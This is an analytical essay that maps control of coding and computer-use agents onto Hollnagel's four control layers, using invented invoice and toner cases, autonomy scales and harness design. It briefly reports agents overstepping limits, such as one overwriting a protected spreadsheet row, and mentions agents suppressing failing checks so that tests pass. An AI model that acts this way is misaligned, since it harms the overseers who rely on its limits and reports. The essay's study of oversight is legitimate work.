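# Who Controls What When People Work with Coding and Computer-Use Agents: Four Layers of Control

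## The four control layers and what being in control means

A coding agent is a language model that reads, writes and runs code through tools until it finishes a task. A computer-use agent is a language model that completes tasks by operating a screen, mouse and keyboard, or a web browser. Both build on the same kind of program as a chatbot, which returns text for someone to read, but an agent's output changes files, running programs and web forms. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) points out that software that operates a user interface on someone's behalf is an old idea in human-computer research. The current products are far more general. Anthropic's documentation page *Computer use tool* describes seventeen functions that its Claude models can call, including taking a screenshot, clicking and typing.

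The model cannot click or type by itself. It acts through a harness, the software that runs its tools, returns the results and enforces permissions. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The smallest harness in the study has about a hundred lines of code, and the largest products have around a million. Agents of any size work in the cycle described in *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026). The harness assembles the relevant information, the model proposes an action, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. Each request by the model to act is a tool call. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the cycle into gathering context, acting and verifying the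 result, and notes that these phases blend into one another.

Someone who gives an agent a task hands over part of the control of the work and keeps part, and it is hard to say which. In the 1970s the engineer Thomas Sheridan ranked automation by levels. Lundberg and Johansson (2020) write in *A framework for describing interaction between human operators* that as the levels rise, the machine becomes more autonomous and communicates less, until the operator gets no information from it. A single level doesn't describe the work of a developer with a coding agent, who may pick the goal, ignore individual edits, and stop the agent halfway because a test result looks odd. The Extended Control Model (ECOM) of Erik Hollnagel, who studies safety and how people work with machines, fits this better. It describes four loops of control that run at once, and one can ask who does the work in each.

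### The joint cognitive system

Hollnagel describes the person and the machine together, as one unit. This comes from cognitive systems engineering, an approach he and David Woods led, which took shape in the early 1980s around nuclear power and other industrial control rooms. Baxter (2011), in *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, says its founders were reacting to the growing complexity that computers brought, to failures such as the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and to models that treated people as simple information processors. In the formal definition Baxter gives, a cognitive system learns from experience and changes what it does to meet "anti-entropic" needs, which roughly means that it keeps order where disorder would otherwise grow. Most living things are cognitive systems, and so are organisations and some machines.

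A joint cognitive system is people and machines described as one unit, by what they do together to keep a process under control. A person using an artefact is a joint cognitive system, and so are two people working together, but one person alone is only a cognitive system. The analyst has to decide where the unit ends, which according to Baxter depends on the purpose of the system and the focus of the analysis. For a coding agent, the boundary might include one developer, the model and the harness, or it might also include the colleagues who review the code or the company that trains the model. A wider boundary makes it easier to find a person inside it who could be said to be in charge.

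Baxter adds that, in practice, the approach deals with joint systems that have at least one of three features: getting a response from the machine takes more than a simple action, the machine is partly unpredictable, or the process runs at a pace the user does not set. A developer and a coding agent together have all three. The developer has to spell out the task, the same request can produce different edits on different days, and the agent works at its own speed while the developer reads something else.

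Some later writers, unlike Hollnagel, include human authority in their definition of a joint cognitive system. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) describes a human-AI joint cognitive system as two cognitive agents that collaborate, with the human in the leading role. This is a reasonable principle for designers, but it is less useful for finding out who controls an agent's work, because it assumes that the human leads.

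### Four loops at the wheel

Hollnagel worked out the four layers for cars with Arne Nåbo of Saab and Ivan Lau of General Motors in *A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control* (2003). By the early 2000s, cars had functions that could take over from the driver in some conditions, so the driver had to cooperate, and sometimes compete, with several automatic systems. The three wanted a model that treated driver and car as a single system. Hollnagel and Woods included the four layers in their 2005 book on joint cognitive systems under the name ECOM.

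Every loop links an intention to an action and the action to an outcome, but loops differ in how they use information. Feedback control corrects a deviation once it is visible, as when a car drifts towards the verge and the driver steers back. Feedforward control acts in advance on a prediction, as when a driver sees a bend and slows down before reaching it. Feedback responds to what actually happened, though always a little late. Feedforward is only as good as the prediction.

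Tracking is the fastest loop. It holds the car's speed, distance from the car in front and lane position almost entirely by feedback, and skilled drivers do it with little effort or attention. Regulating sets the targets for tracking, such as the speed to hold and the car's position relative to other traffic. Overtaking is a regulating task that contains several tracking loops.

The monitoring loop covers the state of the car and driver in relation to the road, including their location, the remaining fuel, and what the signs and traffic indicate. It also produces the plans that the lower loops work from. Targeting sets the destination and the criteria for the drive, such as whether speed matters more than comfort. Drivers judge progress towards the destination loosely, by estimating the distance left. A landmark, the time, or a sudden unease about where they are may prompt them to check.

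Hollnagel and colleagues characterised the layers for driving as follows.

| Layer | Kind of control | Demand on attention | How often it occurs | Typical duration | Scope of automation in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Goal setting (feedforward) | High, concentrated | Seldom, mostly before the journey | Short (minutes) | Low |
| Monitoring | Condition monitoring (feedback and feedforward) | Low for the car, high for traffic and hazards | At regular intervals for the car, continuously for traffic and hazards | Ten minutes to the whole journey | Low |
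| Regulating | Anticipatory (feedback and feedforward) | High for uncommon manoeuvres | Very often in town, less in the country | One second to one minute | Medium |
| Tracking | Compensatory (feedback) | None (it runs below conscious attention) | Continuously | Under one second | High |

The boundaries between the layers are less sharp than they look in a table. Hollnagel and colleagues label regulating "anticipatory" here, but elsewhere in the same paper they describe it as mostly feedback with some anticipation. They give targeting a duration of minutes, but also write that it often covers an extended period. Presumably both are true, since choosing a destination takes a moment and the choice governs the whole trip. Checking progress towards the goal can also move between layers, and they suggest it may count as part of monitoring when a driver does it regularly.

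In the last column, automation is rated high at tracking, medium at regulating, and low at monitoring and targeting. These ratings describe the cars of 2003. Machines then were good at fast, continuous correction against a quantity that a sensor could measure, but bad at reading traffic or weighing one purpose of a journey against another. The definitions of the upper layers don't exclude machines, so the ratings can change while the rest of the model stays the same.

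### How the layers connect

Goals and plans pass down through the layers, and feedback generally passes up. For example, a driver decides to reach a town by six. That goal becomes a route and a rough schedule on the monitoring layer, then target speeds and manoeuvres on the regulating layer, and finally small movements of the wheel and pedals. Feedback from the road may then lead the driver to revise the plan or, more rarely, the goal.

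Disturbances travel along the same links. If the driver has to arrive half an hour earlier, the change starts at targeting and may lead to riskier overtaking, although nothing on the road is different. A disturbance can also start at the bottom layer. When a safety system brakes a wheel, it disrupts the current manoeuvre, and if the disruption is large enough, the driver may have to rethink the plan. Lundberg and Johansson give the example of a cyclist trying to overtake another. The rider feels the bicycle begin to slip before it reaches the speed needed to pass, and has to recognise that the slippery road is the cause. A rider who notices only the wobble will correct the steering and continue a manoeuvre that no longer makes sense.

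The upward link is more fragile, at least in large organisations. Hollnagel (2024), in *Staying in Nested Loops*, describes operators, supervisors, managers and public regulators as loops inside loops. Feedback reaches the people nearest the work within hours or days, but takes months or years to reach those furthest away, after others have filtered and interpreted it several times. These timescales do not apply to the four layers of a single task, because Hollnagel's loops connect people and institutions. But feedback is plausibly filtered between the layers too, because anyone who works only on an upper layer depends on information from the lower ones.

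Earlier models of driving also had levels, but they placed control on one level at a time. In 1985, the psychologist John Michon divided driving into strategic planning, tactical manoeuvring and operational control, and he called for a structure that would let control switch between them at the right moments. Hollnagel and colleagues find the same limitation in Jens Rasmussen's distinction between skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour. They object that drivers do several of these things at once. A driver can hold a lane, overtake a lorry and monitor the fuel gauge and the clock without control switching between levels. Lundberg and Johansson write that ECOM can represent decisions on every layer simultaneously and prescribes no order among them.

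Because the control loops run in parallel, a machine can run tracking while a person runs monitoring, and the two can share regulating. A person who hands the steering to a machine therefore doesn't hand over all control, and "Who is in control?" has at least four answers at any moment. Hollnagel and colleagues also intended the model to help engineers assess a new function, first on the layer it is meant for and then through its effects on the others. In *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* (2026), Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues applied the model to airline crews and their autopilots in a flight simulator.

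### What it means to be in control

Hollnagel and colleagues base their definition of control on its loss, which people generally associate with unwanted events. They consider a driver and car to be in control together if no unexpected conditions arise, or if such conditions arise but the driver and car can still avoid the resulting unwanted outcomes.

Hollnagel and colleagues explain the first part as meaning that the joint system is *able* to prevent unexpected conditions, and they describe being in control generally as having the power or ability to direct events. This is better than the literal reading, under which a car whose driver is half asleep on an empty road is in control as long as nothing unexpected happens. It also makes control harder to observe, since an ability can be missing for a long time before anything reveals it. A run of uneventful journeys, or of uneventful sessions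 with a coding agent, is only weak evidence of control until something goes wrong and the system has to cope.

Hollnagel's 2024 article explains the conditions for recovery using the law of requisite variety, a principle that the cyberneticist Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s. Put simply, a controller loses control when something happens that it cannot recognise or cannot respond to. For example, a driver may not notice ice on the road, or may see it but be unable to stop.

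Hollnagel and colleagues consider control effective only when the joint system is in control on all levels at the same time. They distinguish driving well from achieving the purpose of the drive. For example, a driver can stay in lane and still arrive in the wrong town.

In this model, the joint system must be in control, but a person need not be in control on any layer. Hollnagel later calls whatever maintains control a "regulator", which may be an organisation, a pilot, or a mechanism such as the centrifugal governor that James Watt introduced in 1788 to control the steam in his engines, a job operators had previously done by hand. Lundberg and Johansson note that the relation between person and machine can even reverse. When a ground proximity warning system tells a pilot to pull up, the pilot has no real alternative to obeying, so for that moment the machine controls the pilot.

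A joint system could therefore satisfy the definition with machines doing the work in all four loops. Whether the people in it have the kind of control that ethics or law might demand is a further question, which philosophers discuss under the name of meaningful human control. The 2003 definition is relevant to that question because outcomes are unwanted only relative to the goals on the targeting layer. In 2003 there was no need to ask whose goals those were, because the driver chose where to go. If a machine begins to set or revise goals, somebody has to decide whose goals make an outcome unwanted, and the model doesn't include a way to do that.

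### Limits of the model

ECOM is a qualitative model. It describes the kinds of control a joint system needs and how they connect, but it doesn't measure how much control a given system has. To make it more concrete, Hollnagel and colleagues proposed observable signs of lost control in driving, graded as mild, serious or severe, and suggested that engineers could add mathematical models of particular functions, such as steering, to the framework. Deciding which layer an activity belongs to still takes judgement, and two careful people may well place the same action differently.

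The number of layers is a matter of judgement too. Hollnagel and Woods wrote in 2005 that assuming multiple layers is crucial to the approach but "the specific number of layers or loops is not". Woltjer and colleagues, who quote the remark, tried versions with three and five layers before settling on four. Lundberg and Johansson split targeting into two levels, one for overall goals and one for weighing competing criteria. That split may be useful when people work with agents, because a person can state a goal clearly and unknowingly leave the trade-offs to the machine.

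Lundberg and Johansson raise two more serious complaints. ECOM has no notation for how an episode unfolds over time, even though its inventors dismissed rival models for failing to represent time. It also does not show the human operator and the automation separately inside each loop. Analysts can still use it to work out which functions fall to a person and which to a machine, and several have, but they must supply that information themselves by observing who does what.

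## Assigning a coding task and a computer-use task to the four layers

The answers to four questions usually show who controls an activity in an agent's work: what value or state the activity maintains, who set that value, what signal shows that the work has drifted from it, and who may change that value.

The questions follow from how a control loop works. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) describes people and machines with the same three functions: an input function that produces a picture of the present state, a reference function that holds the desired state, and an output function that acts on the difference. For example, a technician at an industrial oven reads the thermometer, has a target temperature and a tolerance in mind, and turns the dials. An automatic controller does the same with a sensor, a setpoint and a heater.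 The paper offers this framework to designers and leaves its validation to later work, but the framework is useful here without validation because the analyst only has to ask the same questions about a person and a machine.

An activity's layer depends on what it maintains, which may be the text of one edit (tracking), a finished step (regulating), the plan (monitoring), or the goal and its criteria (targeting). Speed is a poor guide to the layer because tracking took under a second in the driving model, while a single agent command may run for ten minutes.

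The party that sets a value may not be the only one that can change it. For example, an agent may extend a limit that a person set. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, rank AI agents inside control systems by their authority to make such changes. Their five levels range from systems whose control laws stay fixed to those in which the agent can create new control structures and objectives while the system runs.

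At each layer, the answers fall into three roles: setting the reference, doing the work, and being able to stop it. The driver of an old car holds all three on every layer. With an agent, the roles are divided, so a person may set a limit, the agent may work within it, and the harness may block whatever crosses it. The ability to stop the work should count only if whoever has it can see a reason to use it while stopping still helps.

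### The invoice bug and the toner order

Suppose a firm's billing program counts invoices issued on the last day of a month towards the following month. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the bug without altering the stored invoices. The restriction matters because an easy way to correct the totals is to change the invoice dates in the database. In a second example, a manager asks a computer-use agent to order a toner cartridge in a browser from an approved supplier for no more than £80.

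| Layer | Invoice bug: what the work maintains | Invoice bug: signs of deviation | Toner: what the work maintains | Toner: signs of deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Correct monthly totals, stored invoices untouched | Totals still wrong, or a stored record changed | A cartridge that fits, an approved supplier, at most £80 | Wrong cartridge, another supplier, a bill above £80 |
| Monitoring | A plan: reproduce the fault, find the cause, correct the calculation, test | The cause lies somewhere the plan did not cover | A plan: find the printer model, search the supplier's site, compare, order | The supplier has none in stock |
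| Regulating | The current step, such as writing a test that fails because of the bug | The test passes before anyone has fixed anything | The right item in the basket, once | Two cartridges in the basket |
| Tracking | One edit or command that does what the agent intended | An error message, an edit in the wrong place | One click or one entry in the right field | The wrong page opens, or the field stays empty |

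The developer's restriction applies at every layer. At targeting, it is a criterion for what a good fix must leave alone. It then rules out certain plans at monitoring, certain steps at regulating and certain commands at tracking. An agent can carry out each command correctly and finish each step of its plan but still break the restriction if the plan includes rewriting the dates.

The price limit works the same way, except that the manager didn't say whether the £80 includes delivery. Somebody has to decide before the order goes through, and whoever decides is doing a small piece of targeting, even if they only click past a delivery charge.

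References can also be set in software. An administrator could give the coding agent read-only access to the database, and the restriction would hold at the tracking layer whether or not the developer mentioned it. Harness makers set references too. Barbaste and colleagues found in Claude Code's source code that the harness imposes phases of research, synthesis, implementation and verification, so Anthropic's engineers have settled part of the plan's shape before any user types a request. Codex CLI used to leave the organisation of the work to the model, but has since gained a planning mode and other fixed structure.

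### Three arrangements

A person and an agent can divide control over these two tasks in very different ways. The person can approve each command, edit or click before the agent carries it out. The agent can instead draft a plan, which the person amends and accepts, and then work while the person can still interrupt. Or the person can state a goal, leave, and inspect the result.

| Layer | Role | Every action approved | Agreed plan, right to interrupt | Goal and final check |
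|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Sets the goal and limits | Person | Person | Person |
| | Fills gaps in them | Agent | Person and agent, while planning | Agent |
| | Can stop | Person | Person | Person, at the end (for toner, only if the check precedes the order) |
| Monitoring | Sets the plan | Agent | Person and agent | Agent |
| | Checks the work against it | Agent | Agent, and the person when watching | Agent |
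| | Can stop | Person, by refusing actions | Person, by interrupting | Nobody before the final check |
| Regulating | Sets the targets for each step | Agent | Agent, within the plan | Agent |
| | Chooses and orders actions | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| | Can stop | Person, by refusing actions | Person, by interrupting | Nobody before the final check |
| Tracking | Sets the exact action | Agent | Agent | Agent |
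| | Acts and corrects | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| | Can stop | Person, before each action | Person, if quick enough | Nobody before the final check |

Approving every action differs from setting a goal and checking the final result only in the cells for stopping, although it looks like the tightest control of the three. The person sets no more of the plan than someone who leaves while the agent works. They set the goal at the targeting layer and approve or block each action at the tracking layer, with little to do in the layers between.

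For the invoice bug, the developer might approve reading a file, running a test and editing a function, and then get a request to run a script against the database. Each request shows only a command, not the plan behind it. A careful developer will infer the plan from the sequence of requests, but approving them doesn't require it. For the toner, the actions are smaller still, and a request to click a point on the screen may tell the manager almost nothing about the purchase. If the person refuses an action, the agent chooses the next one, unless the person adds a written correction, which sets a reference for the step.

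An agreed plan changes who controls the middle layers. The developer can strike "correct the dates in the invoice table" from the draft before the agent writes any such command. The manager can answer the question about delivery if it appears in the plan. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), participants described planning with their agents to reduce later review and repair, and some wrote part of the code themselves to steer the agent. They also said that agents made brittle decisions without detailed instructions, whereas experienced developers account for unstated requirements such as security and performance. One participant gave the example of a request to stop at a certain time, where a good solution would have made the time a parameter. An agreed plan thus gives the person a say at monitoring only over what the plan spells out. It also weakens the gate on tracking,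 since the person now has to notice a bad command as it runs.

A goal and a final check give the developer real power to stop a bad result but give the manager very little, because of a difference between the tasks rather than the agents. The developer can keep the agent's changes on a separate copy of the code until the check is done, so rejecting a bad fix wastes only time, provided the agent couldn't write to the live database. The toner order takes effect at the click. If the manager checks afterwards, they can only read the receipt and perhaps ask for a refund. If they check beforehand, the agent has to pause and wait, and the manager is in effect approving an action.

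### What a single scale of autonomy hides

People usually describe such arrangements with a scale. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and they treat it as a design decision separate from the agent's abilities. To show the difference, they sketch how one computer-use agent, with a fixed model and tools, would handle the same request at five levels, which they name after the user's role. The request is for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since the release of ChatGPT.

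| Level | User's role | Who plans | What the user can do during the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | User | Do the work, call on the agent, approve its suggestions |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent | Edit the plan and the results, take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Agent, with the user's comments | Comment, pause the agent, request changes |
| 4 | Approver | Agent | Supply passwords, clear obstacles, sign off consequential actions |
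| 5 | Observer | Agent | Read the logs, use an emergency off-switch |

If the person and the agent agree on a plan and the person can interrupt, the arrangement fits the consultant level well, or the collaborator level if the person can also take over the work. If the person sets a goal and checks the final result, this is close to the observer level, though an observer has no right to send the result back.

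Approval of every action doesn't fit well at any level of the scale. Feng and colleagues write that even a capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a level 1 agent also waits for approval before it acts on its own suggestions. But a level 1 user does the planning. In the invoice task the agent plans alone, as on level 4, and the developer is literally an approver. Placing the task at level 2 or 3 as a compromise would misdescribe both the developer's right to stop each action, which matches level 1, and the agent's planning, which matches level 4.

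Feng and colleagues run into a related difficulty near the top of their scale. They write that if a level 4 agent can earn money as soon as a user gives one simple approval, its risks are similar to those of a level 5 agent, which needs no approval. They nevertheless propose that independent bodies certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. A tester would first run the agent on a set of tasks without help, then add user involvement step by step until it succeeds often enough. The tester's log could show what kind of help the agent needed, but the certificate would state only the level. A manager who reads "level 4" wouldn't learn whether the approver sees the final price before clicking to approve.

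Different scales also measure different things. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) collects several. One runs from a single automated task to all tasks without oversight, so it measures the range of tasks as much as independence. Another uses "consultant" for the AI's role at level 2, but on Feng and colleagues' scale "consultant" is the user's role at level 3.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adapts five levels of autonomy from Feng and colleagues and adds a second scale, five levels of agency, for the data and systems an agent may reach. Feng and colleagues illustrate the same distinction with an agent that can only use a calculator but does so all day with no one watching. Two scales are better than one for the toner order, since an agent confined to one supplier's site can do less damage than one with the whole web and a company card. But they still don't identify the layer at which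 the person is involved.

### Loops and points of contact

*Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* (Morris, 2026), an article by a cloud specialist at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, uses a simpler division into two loops. The "why" loop turns ideas into working software and revises the ideas based on the result. The "how" loop produces what is needed along the way, such as code and tests, and contains smaller loops for features, for the pieces of a feature and for the code itself. The why loop corresponds roughly to targeting, and the how loop to the other three layers.

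Morris distinguishes three positions for people. Outside the loop, they run only the why loop and let agents run the how loop, which is close to setting a goal and checking the final result. In the loop, they act as gatekeepers where the agent writes the code, and become a bottleneck because agents write faster than people can inspect. On the loop, they build and maintain the specifications, checks and guidance that the agents work with. The positions differ most when a result disappoints: someone in the loop corrects the result or tells the agent to, while someone on the loop changes whatever produced it. For example, a developer who catches the agent about to rewrite invoice dates could refuse the command, or revoke the agent's permission to write to the database for this and every later task.

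The table of arrangements has no column for working on the loop, where the person sets references on the three lower layers in advance and may do none of the work there and approve none of the actions. ECOM can represent this easily once setting and doing are separate roles. The case also shows a weakness in the common picture of supervision as watching. Morris also describes agents that recommend changes to the harness, score their own recommendations and, as confidence grows, get some of them approved automatically. The agents would then set references on the lower layers too. Morris expects humans to keep the why loop "because we're the ones who want what it produces". That explains why people would want to stay at targeting, but someone can want a result and still leave the trade-offs to the agent, as the manager did with the delivery charge.

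The Joint Control Framework of Lundberg and Johansson describes the interaction between person and machine in more detail. The analyst draws six parallel lines, like a musical stave, and marks events on them from left to right in order of time. The lowest three lines correspond to tracking, regulating and monitoring. The next two divide targeting into values (the trade-offs) and effects (the overall goals). The sixth, which has no corresponding layer in ECOM, is for recognising what kind of situation this is. On these lines the analyst marks perception points, where the operator gets information, decision points, where the operator has to decide, and action points, where the operator can affect the process. These points need not fall on the same line. For example, an operator may have to weigh competing goals but be able to act only by changing the speed of one vehicle, which puts the decision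 three lines above the action.

The same gap appears when the manager has to approve the click on "Place order". The manager sees the click and can allow or refuse it, both on the bottom line, but has to decide whether the price is acceptable with delivery and whether this is the right cartridge, which are questions on the lines for values and effects. With an agreed plan, the manager sees, judges and changes the plan, all on one line. This suggests that approval would work better if the agent stopped at the checkout, showed the full price beside the limit and asked whether delivery counts toward it. The information, the decision and the means to act would then all be on the line for values. Lundberg and Johansson describe a similar design for drone traffic over cities, in which a controller sees congestion as a heat map and sets a limit on it directly. The controller can also overrule the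 automation drone by drone, but the work then becomes manual again.

Lundberg and Johansson's framework takes more effort than a four-row table. They had not measured how hard it is to apply or used it through a complete design cycle, and they expect long episodes to need software support. An agent session with hundreds of commands is a long episode, so the framework seems most useful for the few moments in a session when a person decides something.

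### Where the assignment takes judgement

Running the tests is the hardest activity in the invoice task to assign to a layer. An agent may run a test to find out whether an edit took effect, whether the current step is complete, or whether the plan still makes sense. Woltjer and colleagues met the same problem when classifying what crews did in a flight simulator, because pilots look at instruments for many reasons. They classified watching a sensor value as tracking, checking whether values agree with the plan at that moment as regulating, and gathering information to plan ahead as monitoring. This suggests classifying a test run by what the agent compares the result with. That rule is of limited help, because a single run can serve all three purposes and a log records only the command.

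Choosing to correct the calculation and leave the records alone is another borderline case. It follows from a criterion set at targeting because the developer stated a restriction, but it would otherwise be an ordinary choice of approach, which is part of monitoring. The layer of a decision can depend on what somebody said beforehand, so two analysts who disagree about what the developer meant will disagree about the layer.

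Woltjer and colleagues found it laborious at first to assign events to layers consistently. Three raters developed the scheme on data from two crews, then extended it to the others, discussing cases until they agreed on all of them. They stress that the analyst needs to know a lot about how crews fly and how the aircraft's systems work. For a second experiment they renamed the layers goal setting, planning, task execution and action execution, and later they separated short-term from long-term planning because the original layers had been less informative. Their agreement shows that trained people can settle on one scheme through discussion, but it doesn't show whether analysts who had never met would assign the same events to the same layers.

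Feng and colleagues allow an agent's user to be another agent. If a developer had a second agent approve the first one's commands, every "Person" entry in the stopping rows would need rechecking.

### Studies that come close

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have coded sessions of language-model agents by ECOM's layers. This section applies Hollnagel's model to two invented cases, the invoice bug and the toner order. The cases show what follows from each arrangement if people use the rights it gives them, but they are not evidence of how people and agents usually divide the work.

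The closest study to use a classical theory of control is Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), *The Work Behind Delegation*. It starts from Sheridan's account of human supervisory control, in which a supervisor plans, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns. Nineteen experienced developers each worked on a task of their own with their usual agents for about 40 minutes while thinking aloud, then drew a diagram of how they had supervised. From this, Park and colleagues derived seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets (which includes turning repeated guidance into something reusable). The researchers introduced Sheridan's stages before the drawing began and told participants not to feel bound by them, but the introduction may still have influenced the diagrams.

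The seven stages describe only the developer's side, and mostly one activity at a time. Park and colleagues, for example, treat waiting as a stage of supervision, whereas in ECOM all four loops keep running while the developer waits, and the question is who is running them.

Other work is less closely related. *Principal Trait Analysis* (2026) uses a model to read users' prompts in coding sessions and note behaviours that show how far the user directs the agent or passively accepts its output, which again gives a single dimension. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applies three safety analysis methods, including one that Hollnagel developed after ECOM, to coding agents inside an AI company. It analyses a generic scenario reconstructed from public documents, so it has no sessions to classify.

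The largest relevant dataset is in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. An automated classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session, labeled each one as planning or execution, and attributed it to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

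This fits the general pattern of people controlling the upper layers and agents the lower ones, but planning and execution are too coarse to distinguish all four layers. Anthropic defines planning as deciding what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. The approach belongs to monitoring and the other two to targeting. Execution covers the choice of files, code, programming language and commands, which combines regulating and tracking. A developer who sets the goal and the test of success but leaves the approach to Claude could therefore get the same planning share as one who dictates the approach and lets Claude decide when the work is finished.

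## How agents carry out and correct single steps

Tracking and regulating, which Anthropic's study counts together as execution, come apart when one follows an agent from one tool call to the next.

### A coding agent's cycle

The smallest harness that Barbaste and colleagues studied, a research program called Mini-SWE-Agent, is short enough to follow completely. It starts a list of messages with the general instructions and the task. Before each pass, it checks that the run is within its limits on cost, time and steps. It then sends the whole list to the model and adds the reply to the end. The reply contains one shell command, which the harness runs as an ordinary program, adding the output to the list for the next pass. The run ends with an exit message or when it reaches a limit.

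For the invoice bug, the first command might search the code for every function that uses an invoice date. The output names six files, the model replies with a command to open one of them, and the cycle repeats. Between passes the model keeps only what is in the list, so the developer's restriction on stored invoices is one line near the top of a list that may grow to hundreds of entries.

Nine of the eleven harnesses run this kind of cycle, and the larger ones add components at every stage. Before the model replies, they gather project notes, descriptions of the available tools and the recent history of the code. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, call this preparation feedforward because it improves what the model reads but can't detect that the work has gone wrong. Feedback comes afterwards, when the harness runs the action and the model reads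 the result.

If a reply requests several actions, Claude Code's harness runs file reads in parallel and edits one after another. If a reply is cut off for being too long, Pi, a deliberately small harness, runs none of the actions in it, because a truncated command can still look valid.

The cycle stops when the model replies without requesting another tool, so the model usually determines when the work ends. Some harnesses also limit the number of passes. By default, Google's Gemini CLI stops after 100 and Hermes, from Nous Research, after 90, while Pi and an open-source agent called OpenCode have no default limit. If the model has changed code and then gives a final answer without a fresh test result, Hermes starts another pass instead of accepting the answer. People can also write loops that restart the whole cycle, which Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, distinguishes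 from the cycle itself.

### Slips, retries and changes of approach

The smallest correction in a coding task is to a single edit and belongs to the tracking layer. In Claude Code, the model supplies the old text and its replacement, and the harness makes the change only if the old text occurs exactly once in the file. Otherwise, the model gets an error message and can try again immediately.

Other harnesses try to correct the mistake before returning an error to the model. Gemini CLI looks for an exact match, then ignores differences in spacing, then tries looser matches, and if all of these fail, calls a model to fix the request. Hermes and OpenCode each try up to nine matching methods in sequence. This saves passes, but an approximate match could change the wrong passage. Under the strict rule, a model that is wrong about the file's contents gets an error message instead. Mistral Vibe,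 the coding agent of the French company Mistral, switched to the strict rule between April and July 2026. Barbaste and colleagues take this as evidence that stronger models have less need for tolerant matching.

An edit made in the right place can still contain errors. OpenCode adds warnings to the result of every edit. The warnings come from a language server, a program that checks code as someone writes it. Aider, one of the earliest coding agents, checks syntax and style, looks for failing tests, and sends any errors back to the model, up to three times by default. Adding a missing bracket in response to such an error still counts as tracking.

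After a test, the agent often has to do more than repair code. Suppose it writes a test to reproduce the invoice bug, using an invoice dated 30 April, and the test passes although nobody has fixed the bug. The bug may appear only for invoices issued late in the evening, or the test may call the wrong function. Regulating includes choosing which possibility to check next and deciding whether to rerun a failed command or get the result another way. The model makes these choices almost alone. The harness supplies the output and, in some products, also detects repetition.

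### The same cycle on a screen

A computer-use agent starts each step with a screenshot. The model finds its target in the image and replies with an action, such as a click at certain coordinates. The harness carries out the action, waits for the page to respond and takes another screenshot. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks from XLANG Lab and collaborators, the wait lasts three seconds.

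In the toner order, the agent is tracking when it clicks "Add to basket" or retypes a quantity that didn't register. It is regulating when it chooses between searching and browsing, removes a second cartridge from the basket, or switches to the keyboard because its clicks keep missing.

When code fails to compile, the compiler reports the file and line of the error. A click that misses its button often produces no error message, and the screen stays the same, as it also does when a page is slow to respond. The model therefore has to judge from the pixels whether anything went wrong before it can identify the problem.

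The screenshot can also be out of date by the time the agent acts on it. In one task from *OSWorld 2.0*, a pop-up drifts across a travel-booking site while the model is choosing its next action. The close button is clearly visible in the screenshot, but the model clicks where the button used to be. *OSWorld 2.0* notes that the model understood the page correctly but acted too late.

Rechecking work is also easier for coding agents than for computer-use agents. After any edit, a coding agent can rerun the test suite to find out whether what worked before still does. A screenshot shows a computer-use agent only one window at one moment, and repeating an action to see whether it worked may have consequences, such as buying a second cartridge by clicking "Place order" again.

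Macedo ranks ways of verifying work in five levels. The top level is deterministic checks, such as whether a program exits without an error. The next is rules such as a style checker, followed by slow but real evidence such as tests and deployments, then a model's judgement, and last a person's approval. Macedo warns against treating a model's judgement as if it were a deterministic check, and against letting an agent approve its own work. A computer-use agent makes both mistakes when it concludes from a screenshot that an order it placed went through.

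Agents can avoid part of the problem by bypassing the graphical interface. In the *OSWorld 2.0* runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its activity on code, file operations and direct requests to software, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 split its activity about equally between these and the graphical interface. Bypassing the interface carries its own risk, because the interface also protects an application's data. On a purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited a spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed a colleague's approval of a purchase.

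Agents can also take several actions per screenshot, which is faster but gives them less feedback. This did not appear to reduce task completion in *OSWorld 2.0*, where Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of tasks when it could batch its actions and 13.9% when it could not, a difference of about five tasks. Filling in a form is predictable enough that feedforward control works for a few clicks at a time.

Feedback in code has weaknesses too. A test suite covers only what somebody thought to test, and a coding agent can often edit the tests. Barbaste and colleagues found an instruction in Claude Code's source that forbids the model from suppressing or simplifying failing checks to get a passing result, though only Anthropic's internal builds included it.

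### How errors add up

To see how much correction matters, suppose each step goes wrong with probability *p*, the agent catches and repairs a share *c* of its errors, and any unrepaired error makes the task fail. If errors are independent, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability (1 − *p*(1 − *c*))ⁿ. In the table, *p* is 0.01, so 99% of steps succeed without correction.

| Steps | No errors repaired | Nine errors in ten repaired |
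|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74% | 97% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 318 | 4% | 73% |

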